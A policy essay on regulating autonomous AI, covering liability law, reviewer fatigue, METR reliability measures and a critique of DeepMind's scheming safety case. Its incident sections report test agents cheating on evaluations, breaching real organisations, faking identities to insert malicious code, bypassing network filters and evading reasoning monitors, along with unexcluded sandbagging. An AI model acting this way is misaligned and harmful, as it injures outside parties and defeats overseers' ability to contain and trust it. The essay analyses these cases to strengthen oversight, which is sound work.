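In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. California has become stricter. A manufacturer that receives one of the new police notices of a traffic violation must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, and the DMV's proposed revisions would also require reports of stranded vehicles, hard braking and system failures. A longer deadline does little harm if the report is complete. In a case like Cruise's, a duty to hand over the full recording, including the period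 after the first impact, would help the regulator more than a shorter deadline.

The proposed revisions would also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, operating area, speed or the weather it operates in, instead of suspending the whole permit. This would make enforcement more credible, because a regulator whose only sanction would close a company may hesitate to use it over a moderate fault. Suspension is still right when the company has withheld information, because the regulator needs reliable reports to check limits on speed or area.

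### Who pays

Withdrawing a permit protects future passengers and patients but doesn't compensate anyone already hurt. A company might try to avoid paying by arguing that its AI acted autonomously and that no employee chose the harmful act.

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, which often means showing that the company was careless, so the statute does not make companies pay for all the harm their systems do.

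Utah's draft law on clinical AI would go further for systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. Nonalgorithmic reports that it would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone else with the right or ability to set up the system, limit what it does or switch it off. A patient could claim full compensation from any one of them, so she would not have to work out each company's share or lose compensation because the developer had gone bankrupt.

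This definition is so broad that, as Nonalgorithmic points out, it doesn't rule out a hospital becoming a controller by configuring a system. A hospital with more money than the developer would be the obvious party to sue, so it might refuse even good software. It might also demand test results and proof of insurance before buying, which would be a useful second check. Developers could also benefit from being treated as providers, because Utah caps damages for pain and suffering in most malpractice cases.

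When a clinician acts on a wrong output, the draft presumes she met the standard of care unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. The presumption fits the evidence on automation bias, since it puts less blame on a person who had no practical way to notice the mistake.

Liability can also distort review. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, but 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who expects such a jury has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. The share siding with the patient fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist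 who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% against one who had also read it beforehand. The cases were hypothetical, but they suggest that recording an independent first opinion may protect the radiologist in court, and it may also make her a better reviewer.

### Could liability replace approval?

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, a regulator might let them decide when a system was ready. They know more about their software than any official does, and the threat of a lawsuit continues after an approval is out of date. Approval can also weaken that threat. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of device approval blocks many injury claims under state law.

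In a 1984 article on liability and safety regulation, the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability works less well mainly when the company can't pay for the harm or is unlikely to face a lawsuit. Suppose renewal software causes $100 million of harm a year, but only one patient in ten can prove that the software was responsible, so the company pays about $10 million. It would lose money on a $15 million repair that prevented all the harm, even though patients would be far better off. If the company had only $5 million, the threat of liability would be weaker still. Utah's rule on full recovery helps when a company lacks money, but not when patients never learn what hurt them.

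Driverless cars meet these conditions better than prescribing software does. A crash is obvious, the car records it, and insurance can cover the cost. British law already makes the insurer of an automated vehicle pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. But compensation can't bring back someone who has died, and a fault shared by every car could injure many people before the first case reached court.

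Knight also shows the danger of relying on incentives. It lost nearly 40 times as much as it was fined, so it had a strong financial reason to install its software properly and limit its trading, but it did neither. Liability with compulsory insurance could reasonably replace advance approval for harms that are minor, easy to trace and easy to reverse, such as a wrongly refused claim for a stolen bicycle. For prescriptions and driverless cars, a regulator should require both advance approval and liability with compulsory insurance, and ask for proof of insurance before the system makes its first decision.

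## Assuring general-purpose agents, whose tasks have no fixed limits

Prescription renewal software can only renew or refer, and a driverless taxi can only drive. A general-purpose agent takes on whatever its user asks. It works through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account and a program that runs code. Suppose the clinic replaces its renewal software with such an agent and connects it to the patient records, the office email and the bank account. A receptionist might ask it to chase an unpaid bill in the morning and to "sort out Mrs Hall's tablets" in the afternoon.

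The clinic can no longer state its operating limits as a list of permitted drugs, because nobody knows what staff will ask for next. Even on a single request, an agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps could use them in about 10 trillion different sequences, before counting what it might write in an email. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible failures in advance.

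Sampling test cases is also harder for a general-purpose agent. For renewals, the clinic could draw a random sample from last year's requests. A sample of last year's requests to an agent would miss the new tasks staff will give it as they learn what it can do. Small error rates also matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks without error, but only about 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

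Approving every step soon becomes impractical, as with the bank's 50,000 daily payments. Steps that look harmless can also add up to a harmful result. Suppose the agent asks to open a patient's file, then to summarise it, then to email the summary to an address it found online. The last request looks like ordinary correspondence unless the reviewer remembers the first two and checks the address.

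The clinic can still limit what the agent can do, even if it can't list everything staff will ask for. For example, the agent might read records but not change them, send emails only to the clinic's own patients, and have no access to the bank account. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, and testing them is much easier than testing the agent. But they also make the agent less useful, and the agent can use a permission granted for one purpose to do something else.

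### How supervising an agent weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents get worse at it because they get less practice at the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, explaining that as a system does more by itself, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare cases that require human intervention.

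Training may make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a model has done well. If tired reviewers approve any plan with a confident summary, training on those approvals rewards the model for writing confident summaries, which make careful review even harder.

The paper proposes several remedies, which the clinic could apply as follows:

- The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's.
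- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that she can judge related steps at once.
- The agent stops for explicit approval only before consequential steps, such as a payment.
- The clinic runs seeded-error tests, and gives the reviewer a break or a different task when she misses the errors.
- Staff regularly do the work without the agent.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from the result approves it. The receptionist who wants the bill paid should not be the person who checks the payment.

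This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from research on older automation and essay-writing. It doesn't measure how many of an agent's errors reviewers catch, or test the remedies together. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

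They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while its plan is still running. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that learning is impossible. They partly agree with those who want better tools and explanations, but argue that no screen design can cure the fatigue of a long session. They answer the claim that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

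### Why a long time horizon does not mean high reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much agents can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. Task length means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. The 80% horizon is the same measure at an 80% success rate.

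The two figures can be very far apart. In a March analysis, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon at only a little over an hour. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the horizon for a success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a *β* of about 0.6. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of less than half a second.

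The last figure is unreliable. METR found that the curve fits very short tasks badly, because models sometimes fail tasks that should be easy. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the changed results were strictly better. The calculation shows only that neither published horizon can establish 99.9% reliability for tasks of any useful length.

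To show directly that an agent is 99.9% reliable, testers would need to see it complete 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and an agent that completed all of them could still have a failure rate of 1.3%. If each task took a person eight hours, timing one person on each of the 3,000 would take about 12 years of full-time work. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks.

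The latest models are even harder to measure. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
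|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

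Most of METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. In a January note, METR (2026) warned that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Results from real work tend to be less impressive. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data on its own use that the 80% horizon on real tasks there grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. At the research group Epoch AI, six models attempted tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

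The gap between typical and reliable performance may persist even as models improve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that take people years to decades. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length was more like hours or days.

A regulator also needs to know what happens when an agent fails. METR's time horizons are based on whether a model completed a task, not on whether it did damage. An agent that gives up on half its tasks and says so could be safer than one that completes 99% and deletes patient records in the rest. The clinic should therefore set separate acceptance criteria for unfinished work and harmful actions, with much stricter criteria for harmful actions.

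### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several organisations testing agents found that the agents had acted against real computer systems. The tests concerned cyberattacks, so the agents were meant to look for weaknesses, but the testers had not authorised them to attack outsiders.

In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

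The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then found a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

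| | What the testers relied on | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation of the agents | The agents communicated and attacked an outside company | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 |
| Anthropic | Tests confined to their intended targets | Misconfigured tests let models reach real organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |
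| AISI | Agents using the internet only to get the tools they needed | Agents used it to target real people and projects | Security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 |

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents did not escape. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a configuration mistake also made the challenge appear solvable only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

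The activity began on July 25, three days before AISI noticed it. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

There were other cases. AISI was one of two outside testers that reported incidents on the same day in August, and some of the attempts they reported had compromised outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

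### What the incidents show about containment

A claim that an agent can't affect the outside world needs evidence, like any other claim in a safety case. The testers had relied on settings, intentions and good behaviour, and each proved unreliable. In the OpenAI case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, so a developer's failure to notice an escape is weak evidence that none has occurred.

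Controls can also fail again after a developer repairs them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. A regulator should ask a developer to demonstrate containment by having an independent team try to break it, and by measuring how long the monitors take to detect the attempt.

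None of this shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI found misbehaviour in ten runs, nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The clinic can't conclude that an agent based on Mythos 5 would misbehave in a fifth of its tasks, because AISI set a difficult hacking challenge without the usual filters, in a configuration that nobody can buy. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

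AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is reassuring, but it isn't a measurement of how often such activity happens. A business that doesn't record and review what its agents do might never notice that one had sent a message to the wrong person. The incidents are a good reason to require such records, but a much weaker reason to refuse every office agent.

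### When a model recognises a test

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

AISI got a very different result in September. According to The Next Web, it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The two tests measured different things, and Astra may have completed more attacks partly because it is more capable. But a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought the problem was solved.

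Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, since the report describes only an increase in signs of recognition.

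The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model can tell the two apart, 3,000 test cases without a failure may be weak evidence of how it will behave on a real task.

An agent may attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Teaching models to behave well only when the stakes are real would be a poor safeguard, because they may misjudge whether the stakes are real.

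Testers can make tests more realistic, or examine random samples of an agent's real work, so that the agent has no test to recognise. They should also be cautious when a model appears to behave better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had detected the behaviour and shared it. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, less recorded misbehaviour is convincing only if the developer can also show that its monitors would have caught the misbehaviour.

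### DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

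DeepMind's scheming inability safety case avoids the harder task of proving that the model has good aims. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports serious gaps in it. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or described the system's tools and safeguards. It said that the case covered "internal deployment", but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

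The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. Knight Capital's faulty installation caused huge losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases show that access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls can be enough for severe harm, although both were accidents and so don't show that a saboteur would have succeeded.

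Barrett and colleagues' criticism of human oversight applies to any request to rely on a reviewer. DeepMind reasoned that companies' oversight of employees has prevented all but the most skilled from sabotaging them, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or data behind this claim, and no adequate description of the oversight itself. They add that AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can read, and are more likely to fail in the same way at once. Reviewers may also be tired, hurried, or misled by the system. DeepMind could answer part of this criticism by planting errors and sabotage attempts in its agents' work and reporting how many its staff caught.

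Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, Barrett and colleagues argue that such tests can't be enough on their own for a high-stakes decision, and that the developer's procedures and organisation must also be examined.

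The review set a demanding standard by judging the case as support for a decision to deploy, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it that way. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, without which they could not have found these faults. A regulator should be more worried by a developer that publishes no argument or tests.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require a safety case before a training run could continue. This timing makes sense because a case written only for public release would not have covered an agent that reached an outside system during training. The case would need to show that the model can't leave its environment, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time.

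But a model changes as it trains, so a case made at one pause may be out of date by the next. The case should state which results would make it invalid, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. One round of their review took about four person-months, and a developer with thousands of idle chips will want an answer much sooner. Reviewers could examine the containment before training starts and then check only new results at each pause. If the developer is the only judge of the case, it has a strong financial reason to find the case convincing.

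### What authorities now ask of agents

British regulators have mostly applied existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, said the law applies whether a person or an agent deals with the customer. A business whose agent misleads customers could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Reed Smith (2026), a law firm. The CMA's guidance asks businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with an agent if knowing this might affect their decisions, design the agent to comply with consumer law, have people review its performance regularly, and correct problems quickly.

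These duties are sensible for an agent that handles refunds, but they don't specify how many conversations a person should review or how many errors are acceptable. A business could therefore formally comply by reviewing only a very small sample.

The European Commission's AI Act helpdesk says the Act's risk classes apply to agents in broadly the same way as to other AI systems. But the classes depend on a system's intended purpose, which is hard to state for an agent that does whatever its user asks. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "preliminary" and has sought outside technical help with evaluating their safety.

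In Singapore, the emphasis is on testing agents after they start work. Galvez (2026), in *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance*, reports on a May summit where speakers, including the head of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, argued for controls that operate while an agent runs and for accredited outside testers who keep evaluating it. Continuous testing suits agents better than a single approval because it can track changes in both the model and what people ask of it. It still needs a threshold for action, because recording harm in more detail does not prevent it.

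American measures focus on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Illinois has passed a law on audits of these developers. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, signed by President Trump and six technology companies, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company can ignore it if an audit would be too slow or embarrassing.

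Under either arrangement, an audit's value depends on what the auditor is allowed to test. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures might have approved AISI's test, since open internet access was part of AISI's standard method. Auditors should be able to attempt a breakout themselves and publish the result. The terms of access also matter. OpenAI had to approve the published text of METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, and although METR says this changed none of its conclusions, it warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

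### Do existing sector rules suffice?

The British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, which cooperate on digital matters, agree that existing rules cover most agents. There is a good case for this view. Patients need protection from a wrong dose whether a doctor, renewal software or a general-purpose agent chose it, and a medical regulator knows far more about wrong doses than a new AI agency would. Rules based on the harm also don't need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

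OpenAI takes a different position on the most capable models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and promises support for state laws until Congress acts. A large developer may find such rules easier to comply with than its smaller rivals would, which is a reason to examine the details of any rule OpenAI proposes, but not to dismiss the idea.

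The 2026 incidents are the best argument against relying on sector rules alone. The agents were not treating a patient, selling a product or moving a customer's money, so no sector regulator had approved their actions. The people they targeted were not the testers' customers. Computer crime and negligence law may apply afterwards, but neither requires a developer to show that its agents are contained before a test begins.

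Sector regulators also can't easily obtain the evidence they need. A clinic can measure how often its agent sends a wrong message, but it can't find out whether the underlying model recognises when it is being tested or evades monitoring, because only the developer and its chosen testers have the necessary access. A national rule could require developers to give that evidence to the regulators of medicine, finance and transport. The medical regulator would still have to decide whether the clinic's agent may handle prescriptions, and it could reasonably refuse until the clinic had restricted the agent to tools and actions that someone can list and test.
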